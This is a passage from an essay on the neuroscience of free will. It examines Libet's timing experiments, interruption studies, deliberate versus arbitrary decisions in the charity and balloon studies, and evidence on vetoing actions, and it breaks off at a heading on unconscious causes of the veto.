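It is hard to notice exactly when an urge starts because it may have no clear beginning. If it grows over half a second, one person may report when they first felt it and another when it became strong. Even a key press usually lasts more than 200 ms, and people report earlier times when asked about its start than about its end. Becoming conscious of an event also takes time, and the delay may differ between an urge, a touch and the sight of a moving spot.

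People also make errors in registering and remembering the pointer's position. They tend to remember a moving object as further along its path than it was, which would make W too late. Where they are attending on the clock face also predicts the position they report, and experimenters have changed the reports by drawing attention elsewhere. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which W was closer to the key press when the pointer moved faster or the dial had only minimal markings. The pointer's speed presumably doesn't change how long before a movement people decide to make it, so part of the W time must come from the clock.

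Han and colleagues express the problem as a sum. If an event happens at time *t*, then

reported time = *t* + delay before awareness + net effect of the other biases

When the event is a sound, experimenters know the time it occurred, *t*, and can measure the total error. In an experiment by Miller and colleagues, participants' average errors ranged from 40 ms too early to 33 ms too late. Across studies, group averages range from 166 ms too early to 95 ms too late. Each person's reports in Miller's experiment also varied from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of about 111 ms. Averaging over forty trials, as in Libet's series, reduces the uncertainty in the mean to about 18 ms (111/√40), but it doesn't reduce a constant bias.

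Even if Libet's students made errors this large when they timed their urges, the average RP in the spontaneous series would still have begun before the average urge. The RP began 535 ms before the muscle fired. If the students placed their urges 166 ms too early, the true average was about 38 ms before the muscle fired, and if they placed them 95 ms too late, it was about 299 ms before. Clock errors alone could therefore explain Libet's gap only if they were larger than the errors people typically make with sounds.

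People may misreport when they felt an urge, and nobody knows the actual time to check against. Libet used weak pulses to the hand to estimate a correction of about 50 ms, but this correction is valid only if people become aware of a touch and an urge after the same delay. Miller's participants timed their decisions to press a key, and 10–15% of their answers put the decision after the press.

The averages also differ widely between laboratories. W was about −200 ms for Libet's students and about −350 ms for Haggard and Eimer's participants. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, tested 78 people and got averages between −67 and −77 ms. Some of this variation may be real, since Haggard and Eimer's participants usually had more to prepare when they had to choose a hand. But Shum's task was close to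 Libet's and used a clock of the same speed, and its average W was still less than half as long before the movement as Libet's.

Having to time a decision may change the brain activity that precedes it. In *On Measuring the Perceived Onsets of Spontaneous Actions*, Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2006) cite their earlier finding that the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), a region involved in preparing movements, becomes more active when people have to estimate when their intentions began. In *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness*, Kong, Barlerin and colleagues (2026) had 25 people press a key while watching a clock in virtual reality. The early readiness potential (RP) was larger when participants had to report the time of their decision than when they had to report the time of their key press, but only when no tone followed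 the press. Libet recorded the RP while his students were watching for their own urges, so his instructions may have affected both the onset of the RP and the reported time of the decision.

### When later events change the answer

If people simply perceive the moment of decision and remember it, events after the movement should not affect W. In *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution* (2007), Lau, Rogers and Passingham tested this with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which briefly disturbs a patch of cortex with a magnetic pulse through the skull. Participants made a simple spontaneous movement, and the experimenters stimulated the pre-SMA either immediately afterwards or 200 ms later.

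The pulse made participants report an earlier intention and a later movement. The effect was similar in size at both delays, and control experiments showed that it depended on where the pulse was applied and faded if the pulse came too late. So the reported times still depend on brain activity at least 200 ms after the movement. But the pulse may have disturbed the memory of an experience that had already happened, or the process of estimating its time, so the result doesn't show that the experience of intending came after the movement.

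Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, gave people false information about when they had moved. In their first experiment, a beep sounded 5 to 60 ms after the action, as if to mark the moment of the response. The longer the delay, the later people said they had decided, and the relationship was linear. At every delay except 5 ms, the average reported decision came after the muscles had begun to act. In the second experiment, participants watched their own hand on video, and they reported deciding 44 ms later when the video was delayed by 120 ms than when it was not.

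Banks and Isham concluded that people largely infer when they decided from when they seem to have responded, and that any brain event before the response could have "at most, a small influence". The data don't establish the second claim, because W, the reported time of the decision, moved by only 37% of the 120 ms video delay. Something else, perhaps a real memory of deciding, may have limited the shift. But participants could also feel their hand move, so the movement itself may have seemed less than 120 ms late. Without knowing how late it seemed, one can't say how much of W is inference.

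A beep could also affect how people read the clock. If it draws attention to the pointer's position when it sounds, people may report a position closer to that one even though their sense of when they decided hasn't changed. Han and colleagues describe evidence for this effect in experiments on how people time actions and sounds.

The shift has been replicated, whatever its mechanism. Kong and colleagues played a tone 250 ms after the key press, and participants reported both the press and the decision as later than they did without a tone. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025) describes a similar shift in one paralysed person, whose brain implant could trigger electrical stimulation of the muscles. The felt times of intending and moving drew together more strongly than those of an action and its effect, although controlling movement through an implant may have exaggerated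 this.

If moving makes people report their intention as closer to the movement than it was, then people in Libet's task were aware of their intentions earlier than they said. Correcting for this would narrow the gap Libet found between the start of brain activity and awareness, whereas his own correction widened it.

Bodily feedback seems to affect W less than sights and sounds do. Shum and colleagues had participants hold a hand and forearm in water at 10 °C for 20 seconds before a block of twenty trials. If feeling in the pressing hand helps to set W, numbing that hand should change it. W averaged −76 ms after chilling the right hand (which pressed the key), −67 ms after chilling the left, and −77 ms after warm water. The statistics favoured no difference between these conditions. But the numbness may have been too mild to matter, or the pain may have cancelled its effect. Participants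 could also still feel and hear enough to know that they had pressed.

The experiments so far concern *when* people think they decided. Bear and Bloom (2016), in *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, found that a later event can also affect *what* people think they chose. Participants had to choose quickly from a set of options before a randomly selected one stood out. They then reported whether they had chosen that one.

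Bear and Bloom had participants choose one of several options before one of them stood out. Participants could not know which one it would be, so with five options, for example, their choice should have matched it one time in five. But when an option stood out soon after participants felt they had chosen, they reported a match more often than expected by chance. The later event had influenced a choice they thought they had already made. Bear and Bloom suggest that people may systematically overestimate how much consciousness contributes to their choices.

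This result is harder to dismiss than a misread clock, because participants didn't have to watch a dial and the error concerned the choice itself. But the error appeared in hurried choices, and only when the second event closely followed the choice. It shows that people can misjudge the order of a choice and another event a fraction of a second apart, which is about the precision that Libet's argument needs. It gives no reason to think that people make the same mistake when the two are weeks apart.

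### Interrupting people before they move

Researchers can also study intentions by asking about them before the action can distort the answer. In 2008, Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett had people move whenever they liked while tones sounded at random times. They told participants to ignore a tone if they were not intending to move when it sounded, but to cancel the movement if they were.

The method estimates when people become aware of an intention to move by finding when tones become scarce before completed movements. Suppose awareness begins 1.4 seconds before movement. If a tone sounds two seconds before the planned movement, the person is not yet aware of an intention, so the movement goes ahead. If it sounds one second before, the person is aware of the intention and cancels. Many tones therefore occur two seconds before completed movements, but few occur one second before. *Timing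 and awareness of movement decisions* (Guggisberg and Mottaz, 2013) gives the average as 1.4 seconds before movement, about seven times as early as Libet's W.

*Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* tested the same people with both methods, so differences between participants can't explain the discrepancy. The interruption method again put the onset of intention significantly earlier than the clock did. The paper argues that the two methods measure the same intention at different phases. On this account, the clock measures when people can report an intention unprompted, and the interrupting tone detects it earlier, when they can report it only if asked.

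Matsuhashi and Hallett had proposed much the same idea, with two thresholds. As preparation for a movement builds, it first reaches a level at which people can become aware of their intention if asked, and later a level at which they notice it without being asked. People can also be unaware of many other things until asked about them, such as the pressure of a chair against their back.

Using a tone introduces its own biases. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, point out that the method assumes people can check their intentions instantly and without disturbing them. If the check takes 300 ms, a person who hears the tone 1.4 seconds before moving reports their state 1.1 seconds before moving, so the estimated time of the intention is 300 ms too early. The tone may also change the process it interrupts.

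In their own version, Gavenas and colleagues asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press the space bar whenever they felt like it. If the students heard a tone, they were to stop and say whether they had been preparing to move. The instruction to stop let the experimenters distinguish students who were preparing from those so close to moving that they pressed anyway.

Earlier experimenters had reported an RP before tones when people said they were preparing, but not when they said they weren't. Gavenas and colleagues found no such difference in the 20 students with a usable RP. Their data were about eleven times more probable if the early signal was the same in both cases than if it differed. An RP did appear before tones that came too late for people to stop. When the experimenters deliberately mixed those trials with the ones in which people said they were preparing, an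 apparent link between RP and awareness returned. Such mixing probably explains the earlier results.

But another signal, a rhythm over the motor cortex that weakens before movement, was weaker before "yes" answers than before "no" answers. The evidence for this difference was convincing under one of the two statistical methods used and inconclusive under the other.

Their explanation of the answers makes them weaker evidence of early awareness. They simulated several models, and the best fit came from a stochastic accumulator model in which the answers depended on whether activity rose or fell in the 200 ms *after* the tone. If this is right, "Yes, I was preparing" partly describes what happened after the question. But the same pattern would appear if the answers depended on some signal unrelated to the RP, so the model is only one possible explanation.

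### Knowing what comes next

Part of the difficulty is that "Were you preparing to move?" is a strange question to ask about a movement with no purpose. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, used a purposeful task instead. Touch-typists had a minute to type as many members of a category, such as animals, as they could. A tone sometimes interrupted them between words, and they were asked, "Were you about to type your next word?" Those who said yes then had to type the word.

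"Yes" answers became more common as the expected start of the next word approached. They reached 50% at 1,081 ms before it in the first experiment, with 23 people, and at 1,295 ms in the second, with 28. When Huang and colleagues corrected for a bias in their method, the estimates moved to about 1.8 seconds. All these figures are imprecise. The interruption prevented the action, so they had to estimate from the person's usual typing rhythm when it would have started. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1,766 to 395 ms.

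People in this experiment often had a specific answer about what they were going to do before they acted. Huang and colleagues argue that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that people only invent their intentions afterwards, and on that point their design is better than Libet's. But thinking of the word "giraffe" is different from intending to press the G key now. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate finding a word from preparing to type it, so the search for a word may account for much of the extra second.

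They also recorded brain activity from 26 people, and an RP-like signal was stronger before "yes" answers than before "no" answers. This conflicts with Gavenas and colleagues' result, unless the two groups recorded different signals. The signal in the typing task was further forward on the head than the usual RP and larger than the signal before uninterrupted typing. It should not have been larger if the tones had simply sounded partway through ordinary RPs. It may have more to do with finding words than with moving fingers. There was also weaker evidence that brain activity had already begun to favour the hand that would type the first letter.

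These experiments suggest several reasons why interruptions give earlier times than the clock. People can recognise an intention more easily when asked about it than they can notice it unprompted. The movement shifts clock reports later, while the time needed to answer a question shifts interruption estimates earlier. People may also be reporting different intentions. Someone who has agreed to press a button every few seconds can truthfully say "yes, I was about to" without having formed the proximal intention to press *now*. Libet's students drew the same distinction in the series where they had done some planning.

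### A late stage of awareness, or a later inference?

Guggisberg and Mottaz favour the view that awareness of a decision builds up gradually and that W marks the end of this process. Libet's method requires people to report a gradual experience as a single moment, and they pick the moment when the decision seems final. In one experiment Guggisberg and Mottaz cite, people continuously adjusted a joystick to show how inclined they were to move, and their awareness appeared much earlier than a single reported moment would suggest.

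Guggisberg and Mottaz also distinguish having an experience from examining it. A person can be absorbed in a film without thinking "I am now watching a film". Similarly, someone may consciously lean towards moving before noticing that they have decided to. Damage to the angular gyrus, part of the parietal lobe, can leave people able to make conscious decisions but unable to say when they made them. This suggests that the two abilities depend partly on different brain areas.

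If this view is right, premise 2 is false, because awareness begins before W. The brain activity before W might then accompany conscious preparation that people had no reason to report. Awareness still might not come before the brain activity, though. 1.4 seconds before movement is earlier than the RP's onset in Libet's spontaneous series, but in many other experiments the RP begins up to two seconds before movement.

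A fairer comparison would match early awareness with early brain activity and late awareness with late activity. An early sense of being about to move could be compared with the general preparation in the early RP, and W with the brain's commitment to one movement. Guggisberg and colleagues made the second comparison in seven people who chose between left and right. Very fast rhythms in the motor cortex began to favour one hand an average of 194 ms before the movement, and people reported deciding 255 ms before it. The difference was not statistically significant, but a short lag in either direction could easily go undetected in such a small group.

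Banks and Isham hold the rival view that people mostly infer W, knowing that they moved and assuming that they decided just before. This view damages Libet's timing argument even more, because a time that is mostly guessed from the movement cannot show that awareness came after the RP began. A sceptic therefore cannot rely on Libet's 350 ms and also say that people make up the time of their decisions.

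A sceptic can still challenge conscious control without relying on the 350 ms gap. If people work out after acting that they must have decided, perhaps there was no conscious decision to remember. *Retrospective construction of the judgement of free choice* (2009) gives this some support, reporting an experiment in which people sometimes seemed to judge only afterwards that they had started an action intentionally. Wegner held roughly the same view.

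Errors about timing are not enough to support that argument. A woman who works out that she must have locked the door at eight, because the news was starting, may still have locked it deliberately. Similarly, people can infer *when* they decided without inferring *that* they decided. Bear and Bloom's experiment comes closer to supporting the sceptic, since people were wrong about the choice itself, but only by a small margin in time. Huang's typists could often name their next word before typing it, so they could not have inferred their intention from a finished action.

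The evidence fits a mixture of the two views better than either alone. People seem to have some access to their intentions before they act, at least when asked, but they seem to estimate the exact time from other information, including when the movement seemed to happen. If so, W is too imprecise to support premise 2 as Libet's argument requires. It is also too imprecise to show that awareness came before the brain began to prepare, so defenders of conscious initiation can't rely on it either.

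Clock errors alone can't explain the seven-second lead in Soon and colleagues' brain scans. But the experimenters asked participants when they had made the decision, not when they had first leaned towards one button. Guggisberg and Mottaz suggest that people asked when they began deliberating would have given much earlier times, perhaps early enough to match the scans. However, the two buttons were identical and participants were told to act on an urge, so it is unclear what they would have deliberated about.

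## Do arbitrary movements tell us about decisions made for reasons?

Libet's students had nothing to deliberate about either. Their agreement to take part gave them a reason to flex a wrist at some point, but not at one moment rather than a second later. Premise 3 is that what is true of movements like these is also true of decisions in general, including the decision to return a lost wallet.

Philosophers have long called the freedom to pick when nothing favours either option "liberty of indifference". Most don't think it is the freedom that matters for praise and blame, since nobody deserves credit for flexing a wrist at one moment instead of the next.

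### A task without reasons

Scientists praised Libet's work as groundbreaking, while philosophers often dismissed it. In *The neuroscientific study of free will* (2014), Schlosser tries to explain this difference by arguing that the experimenters' working definition of a free choice doesn't capture what philosophers mean by free will. On most philosophical views, free actions are actions done for reasons. The reason needn't be a good one, and the person needn't have thought about it beforehand, but the action has to make sense from that person's point of view. The timing of a wrist flexion in Libet's task doesn't meet even this modest standard, and Schlosser calls the freedom involved "insignificant and uninteresting".

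Experimenters designed the task this way because they wanted choices that came entirely from inside the person, and a reason usually concerns something outside, such as the price of a house. Schlosser thinks this contrast between internal and external causes is false. He borrows an example from the psychologist Bertram Malle, in which Jack buys a house because it is secluded and Jill buys one because she wants privacy. Jack's explanation mentions only the house and Jill's mentions only her desire, but each purchase depended on both the buyer's mind and the house. Jack had to believe that the house was secluded, and Jill needed a house that offered some privacy. An experiment that removes every outside influence therefore removes most reasons as well.

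Friederike Schüür and Patrick Haggard, who had himself used Libet's method in the 1999 experiment on the two hands, made a related objection in 2011. In Libet's task, no signal prompts people to move, and they have no preference or goal that favours one moment. If the purest voluntary action is one that no input explains, it can only come from a self that starts actions without anything setting it off, like Aristotle's unmoved mover. Such a self explains nothing, because we would still have to ask why it acted at that moment. And if experimenters found something that influenced it, they would have to exclude that influence from the task as another cue.

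Schüür and Haggard proposed that self-generated actions come from combining many kinds of information. Two people with the same information may act differently because they have different histories and characters, and this is how the self contributes to the action. They admitted that the definition isn't very intuitive.

Libet could reply that simple decisions are useful to study because they involve fewer complicating factors, as with simple cases used to study the charge on the electron. The comparison works only if experimenters can remove reasons without changing the process of deciding. If deciding consists largely of responding to reasons, removing them leaves a different process or only part of the original.

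### Noticing an intention and forming one

The philosopher Marc Slors sharpens the objection by distinguishing intentions that people merely become conscious of from intentions that they consciously form.

Suppose you go out for ice cream. The shopkeeper asks which flavour you want, and you realise only then that it has to be banana. You are conscious of your intention to order banana, but you weren't aware of anything that led to it. When you plan a family holiday, by contrast, you look up destinations, ask what everyone would like, compare the options and settle on France. You could not have formed the intention to go there without the information you consciously gathered and compared.

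We can infer that the banana intention formed outside consciousness almost from its description alone, without measuring brain activity. The intention must have come from somewhere. If it had come from a conscious process, such as comparing flavours, you would have formed it consciously, like the plan to visit France. So it came from a process you were not conscious of. Slors argues that the intentions in Libet's task are like the banana one, because the students had nothing to compare. On this view, Libet's finding that unconscious activity came first is unsurprising.

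Slors's argument is weakest in assuming that consciously forming an intention takes some deliberation. Mele's silent "now!" seemed to him to express a conscious decision, although he had weighed nothing. Slors thinks we misunderstand our own experience if we believe we can produce an intention by conscious effort alone. But if Mele is right, people can consciously decide without deliberating, and Libet's task does test whether such decisions start actions. Slors's argument therefore damages premise 3 by showing that the task is a poor test of deliberation, but it doesn't show that the task tests nothing.

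Deliberation isn't fully conscious either. The philosopher Richard Holton has argued that when two options look equally good, unconscious preferences often determine which one we choose. Slors accepts this. You may choose France because of a liking for it that you never noticed, but you still consciously started the search, set out the options and stopped looking once you had settled. A sceptic could answer that the brain processes underlying these steps produce the decision by themselves, whether or not anyone is conscious of them. The holiday example can't rule that out, but it does show that choosing a holiday involves a great deal that Libet's students weren't doing.

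### Donations that matter and donations that don't

If arbitrary and deliberate decisions involve the same brain processes, the philosophical objections are weaker. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of decision in the same people.

The experimenters recruited twenty people from the California Institute of Technology and the surrounding area who were active in social causes. Each person rated fifty charities from 1 to 7 by how much they would like to support them. The experimenters then showed the charities in pairs, and the person pressed one key with the left index finger or another with the right. In the deliberate blocks, the key press chose which charity might receive $1,000. In the arbitrary blocks, both charities might receive $500 whichever key the person pressed. A lottery determined which choices led to real donations.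 The experimenters occasionally asked memory questions to make sure that people read the names even when their choice made no difference.

Participants saw the same screen and used the same keys and fingers in both conditions. The experimenters excluded one person with a poor signal and another who responded very slowly, leaving 18.

| | Deliberate | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 2.33 s | 0.99 s |
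| Choices that matched the earlier ratings | 91% | 52% |
| People whose signal showed a reliable RP-like slope in the last second | 5 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

People took longer to make deliberate choices when they had rated the two charities similarly, but similar ratings did not affect how long they took to make arbitrary ones. This suggests that they weighed the charities only when choosing deliberately.

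In scalp recordings, Maoz and colleagues found an ordinary readiness potential (RP) lasting about 1.2 seconds before arbitrary choices, but no RP that they could distinguish from zero before deliberate ones. The lateralized readiness potential (LRP), which tracks preparation to move a particular hand, was about the same in both.

To explain the difference, they extended Schurger's accumulator model. In their version, each option has a running total, and the first to reach a threshold of 0.3 determines the choice. One pair of totals reflects how much the person values each charity and determines deliberate choices. Another pair, in the supplementary motor area (SMA), determines arbitrary choices.

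For the easy choices, the fitted push towards the preferred charity in a deliberate choice is 0.23 and the leak is 0.52. Without noise, that charity's total would level off at 0.23/0.52, or about 0.44, which is well above the threshold. The other charity's total would level off at about 0.12. Random fluctuations have a standard deviation of only about 0.08, so the less-liked charity rarely wins. In an arbitrary choice, the two totals would level off at about 0.45 and 0.40, and the fluctuations are nearly three times as large, so chance largely determines which total reaches the threshold first.

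In the earlier coin example, the average score rose before each "movement" because a score of +4 triggered it. If a bell in another room had triggered the movement instead, the average score beforehand would have been flat, even though the tossing was the same. The electrode that records the RP sits above the SMA, and the model similarly produces an RP when the SMA's fluctuations trigger the key press, but only a slight slope when something else does.

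### How far the missing signal goes

The evidence that deliberate choices had no RP was inconclusive in the original analysis. When Maoz and colleagues measured the signal relative to a period just before the key press, the data were about three times more probable if there was no RP than if there was one. A test of the slope gave somewhat stronger evidence, at least for the hard choices. They concluded that the RP was absent or at least much smaller.

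The deliberate choices also took more than twice as long as the arbitrary ones, which could have distorted the comparison. So the experimenters compared each person's faster deliberate choices, at 1.63 seconds on average, with the same person's slower arbitrary ones, at 1.40 seconds. The difference in the RP remained.

Another objection is that the deliberate choices weren't self-initiated. Perhaps the name of a favourite charity acted as a cue to press left or right, much like a traffic light. Maoz and colleagues answer that fifty charities make 1,225 possible pairs, far too many for anyone to have memorised a response to each, and that cues wouldn't explain why people took longer to choose between closely matched charities. This is a good answer to the claim that the responses were automatic, but the names still supplied outside information, and the RP may be smaller when people rely more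 on such information. Even so, that would do little to defend premise 3, since most decisions made for reasons rely on outside information too.

Maoz and colleagues didn't ask people when they became aware of their choices, because they distrusted W times and because watching a clock can change the RP. They therefore don't claim to have shown that consciousness plays a larger role in deliberate decisions than in arbitrary ones. They also don't suggest that deliberate decisions have no earlier causes in the brain, which they think would amount to believing in a mind separate from the brain.

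### Free and forced choices

Enikos' *Το μυστήριο της ελεύθερης βούλησης* ("The mystery of free will", November 2026), a Greek news item, reported research that seems to support the opposite view. In its example, you are queuing at a bakery and decide on a doughnut instead of a tart, but only tarts are left when you reach the counter, so you buy one. Choosing the doughnut and settling for the tart feel very different, but the brain apparently handles them in similar ways.

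In *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, published in March, Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from 49 people who were collecting coloured balloons for an imaginary party. If a balloon had two colours, they could choose either, and if it had one, they had to take that colour. They pressed a key with the right middle finger as soon as they had decided, and then indicated which colour they had chosen. This kept the decision about the balloon separate from any choice between hands. Free choices took 1.10 seconds on average and forced ones 0.86 seconds.

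Fong and colleagues looked for two signs that a signal tracks a decision as it builds up. The signal should climb more steeply when people respond quickly, and it should reach about the same level just before the response however long they take. A positive signal over the back of the head, which earlier research had linked to people's judgements about what they see, showed both signs in free and forced choices. The rhythm over the motor cortex that weakens before movement also showed them, but less consistently. A readiness potential over the left motor cortex looked more like a late gate that releases the movement. None of the three signals differed reliably between free and forced choices just before the key press.

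The two experiments made different comparisons, so this result contradicts the donation experiment less directly than it may seem to. Maoz compared decisions in which participants had a reason to prefer one option with decisions in which they had none. Fong compared having two options with having one, and even in the forced condition participants had to identify a colour and commit to it. Neither of Fong's conditions reproduced Libet's task, in which people choose when to move and have no reason to prefer one moment over another. Fong and colleagues also didn't find the usual RP at the top of the head in either condition, so their results can't show whether that signal comes before both arbitrary and deliberate decisions.

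Their work does raise two doubts about Maoz's explanation. They cite earlier experiments in which the RP was larger before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones. They also warn that an electrode at the top of the head can pick up the positive decision signal from further back, and they processed their recordings to separate that signal from the RP. Maoz and colleagues don't describe doing this. If weighing charities produced a strong positive signal, it could have cancelled some of the negative RP and made it seem absent.

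Fong and colleagues also discuss a model with a single accumulator for both kinds of decision. Random fluctuations dominate it when people have no reason to prefer any option, and preferences and goals dominate when they do. This model is simpler than Maoz's pair of mechanisms, and the balloon results fit it well. A shared mechanism would still not make premise 3 true, because agency depends largely on what goes into the accumulator, and on both models that differs between Libet's task and a decision made for reasons. In their popular account, which SciTechDaily carried, the researchers make a similar point, that two people can go through the same neural process and reach the same choice for completely different reasons.

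### Every decision still has to reach the muscles

A defender of premise 3 can accept all this and reply that carrying out the decision still requires a final movement. However long someone compares two charities, they still have to press a key to choose one. Libet came to generalise from wrist movements partly for this reason. If the final step always begins unconsciously, earlier deliberation may seem to come too soon to help control the action.

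The donation experiment makes it hard to base this reply on the RP. People had to prepare a finger movement in both conditions, so a signal of general motor preparation should have appeared in both. The LRP, which did appear in both, and the motor signals in the balloon experiment support the reply better. They are reasonable evidence that different kinds of decisions share a final stage.

That stage need not determine much, however. In Libet's task, participants had only to choose when to move, so whatever determined the timing determined the whole decision. In the donation task, the important choice was which charity to support, and 99% of the easy deliberate choices matched ratings people gave before the main experiment. Fluctuations in the motor system may have slightly changed when people pressed a key, but they evidently didn't determine which charity people chose. The possibility that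 a donor could have pressed the key a fifth of a second later is a poor reason to deny them credit for a generous donation.

Some decisions also involve no movement at the time. A person who decides not to answer an insulting message has no movement to start, and one who decides in March to visit France in August won't pack for months. Slors thinks such a plan can work by preparing the person to respond later, even if something unconscious triggers the response.

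A sceptic could claim that unconscious processes choose the charity before the person is aware of having chosen. Maoz's experiment doesn't rule this out, but the claim would need separate evidence. Soon's brain scans can't provide it, because participants chose between two equally good buttons, and *Proactive Recruitment of Frontoparietal and Salience Networks for Voluntary Decisions* notes that findings of predictive brain activity typically come from arbitrary choices. Even if brain activity did predict a reasoned choice, it might only reflect the person's reasons, since the ratings Maoz's participants gave the charities predicted nearly all of their deliberate choices.

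## Can consciousness stop an action that began unconsciously?

Libet thought that free will could survive even if every voluntary act begins unconsciously, because a person who becomes aware of an urge still has time to veto it. On his corrected figures, awareness comes about 150 ms before the muscle fires. During the last 50 ms, the motor cortex is already activating nerve cells in the spinal cord and the rest of the cortex can no longer stop the movement, which leaves about 100 ms for a veto.

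Libet pictured unconscious initiatives "bubbling up" in the brain and conscious will selecting which go ahead. He thought this fitted ordinary morality, since most of the Ten Commandments tell people what not to do. He also considered a more active role for consciousness, as a trigger that every action needs, but rejected it because people complete habitual actions without noticing any wish to perform them.

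### Libet's veto trials

Some of Libet's students said they had felt an urge to move and suppressed it. Most people have suppressed urges, such as an urge to shout an obscenity at a professor. But Libet had no brain recordings of the students' vetoes, because there was no movement to trigger the computer.

To record a veto, Libet needed to know when the movement would have happened. He and his colleagues therefore told students to prepare to move at a pre-arranged time and then stop themselves 100 to 200 ms before it. A large readiness potential appeared before the veto, and Libet took this as a sign that the students really were preparing to act.

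This is weak evidence for his proposal. The students knew from the start of each trial that they were not going to move, so it is doubtful that they ever intended to. Their RP could reflect getting ready, or just imagining the movement. No urge arose on its own either, since the experimenters had set the time, and the students had decided to stop before the trial began. The trials therefore can't show whether someone who notices an unexpected urge can cancel it within 100 ms. They do show that a large RP can occur without a movement.

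### A duel with a computer

A better test would interrupt people who really meant to move. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues published such a test in 2016. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a "duel" between a person and a computer.

Ten people each faced a screen and had a button on the floor by one foot. When a light on the screen turned green, they waited about two seconds and then pressed the button whenever they liked. They won a point if they pressed while the light was green and lost one if they pressed after it turned red.

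In the first stage, the computer turned the light red at random times. The experimenters trained a classifier on the scalp recordings from this stage to recognise the brain activity that comes before a press. In the second stage, the classifier monitored each person's brain signals and turned the light red when it detected this activity. In the third, the participants knew that the computer was predicting their movements and tried to be unpredictable. Electrodes on the calf showed when the muscle became active.

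Participants beat the computer on about two trials in three when the red lights were random, but on only one in three when the classifier controlled them. What happened on the other trials depended on when the light changed:

| When the light turned red | What the participant did |
|---|---|
| More than about 200 ms before muscle activity | Almost never moved |
| From about 200 ms before muscle activity | Often began to move, but stopped before pressing the button |
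| After muscle activity had begun | Usually completed the press |

The trials without any movement are ambiguous, because the computer might have predicted a press when the person wasn't about to make one. Two findings suggest that people did cancel a press on at least some of them. First, on 40% of trials in the last two stages, the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green. Many of these predictions came more than 200 ms before the person moved, so the computer could sometimes detect a press that early. Second, the rhythm over the motor cortex that weakens before movement had already weakened when the light turned red on the ambiguous trials, but not when it turned red at random in the first stage.

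Schultze-Kraft and colleagues concluded that people can cancel a movement until a "point of no return" about 200 ms before the muscle becomes active. The readiness potential (RP) began more than 1,000 ms before muscle activity, so people could still stop for some 800 ms after it began.

Mele had described an experiment like this in 2009, as one he would run if he had a laboratory. In his chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020), he sets out the sceptical argument that the experiment tests. According to this argument, the process leading to a movement in Libet-style experiments passes the point of no return well before the person decides, somewhere between 550 ms and several seconds before the muscle moves. The same is probably true of all decisions, and a decision that comes after the point of no return isn't free, so probably no decision is free.

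The duel produced cases in which preparation began but no movement followed, which were missing from Libet's main experiment, and Mele concludes that the first step is false. He doesn't need to dispute the claim that decisions made after the point of no return are unfree, though he notes that compatibilists may reject it because, if determinism is true, every process passes its point of no return very early.

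The duel is therefore strong evidence against the weak version of premise 1, that the early RP determines that the person will move. It doesn't directly test the much earlier but weaker signals that Soon and colleagues found.

### Is there time for a conscious veto?

The same result is a problem for Libet's idea of a conscious veto. He placed the veto between 150 and 50 ms before muscle activity, which is entirely after the point of no return. If people can't cancel a movement in the last 200 ms before it begins, and become aware of their urge only 150 ms before it, then awareness comes too late to start or stop the movement.

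But the 200 ms figure marks when the red light appears, and the brain needs time to respond to it. Reimer (2022), in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?*, describes a standard model of stopping as a race. Signals to move are already on their way to the muscles when the person sees the red light, which triggers signals to stop. If the stop signals catch up in time, the limb stays still. A person who vetoes their own urge doesn't have to react to a light, so they might be able to start the veto later than the 200 ms point. Nobody has measured how long an unprompted veto takes.

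Other estimates also leave some time to stop an action. Matsuhashi and Hallett interrupted people with tones and put the point of no return at about 130 ms before the action, according to *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time* (2019). The W time is too imprecise to establish when the time for stopping begins. If people can recognise an intention a second before they move, as the interruption experiments suggest, they may have much longer than 100 ms to stop.

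The point of no return may be a level of activity rather than a fixed time. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* reviews evidence that muscles sometimes start to activate even when a person successfully stops, and that a visible movement follows only if the activity passes a certain level. *Simulating the point of no return in human volitional action* (2025) suggests this may be because practice builds brain circuits whose activity feeds back on itself, so that once they "ignite" the person can't hold the movement back. If this is right, the timing of the point of no return will vary with how fast the activity rises. Blankertz and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to identify on a single trial.

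### Stopping without a red light

In the duel, people stopped in response to a light. *Limits of Free Won't* (2017), a post on the blog Conscious Entities, objects that they did not choose to veto anything and merely followed a signal agreed in advance. The objection is fair, because the duel shows that people can reverse their preparation to move but doesn't show that a conscious choice can reverse it.

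Brass and Haggard (2007), in *To do or not to do*, looked for the brain activity that goes with a self-chosen veto. They scanned people's brains during a version of Libet's task, asking them to prepare a movement and then cancel it on trials of their own choosing. One area of the fronto-median cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, was more active when people cancelled than when they went ahead. A similar region is active when gamblers decide to stop chasing their losses, according to *What makes the dorsomedial frontal cortex active during reading the mental states of others?* (2013). Brass said in Scientific American's *Impulse Stopping* that the inhibition might act directly on the motor cortex or on the areas that form intentions to move.

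A self-chosen veto is hard to study because it leaves no behaviour to measure. The experimenters could not be sure that a participant who stayed still had first prepared to move, since some may have decided early on not to move in that trial. Later experiments tried to strengthen the urge to act, for example by giving people a painful stimulus to avoid. These suggest a wider network, which *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action* (2017) lists as parietal and lateral prefrontal areas and the pre-supplementary motor area. So the 2007 result identifies a plausible part of the stopping mechanism, but perhaps not all of it. Because blood-oxygen signals are slow, the result also can't show whether the veto started before or after the person was aware of it.

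### Does the veto have unconscious causes too?

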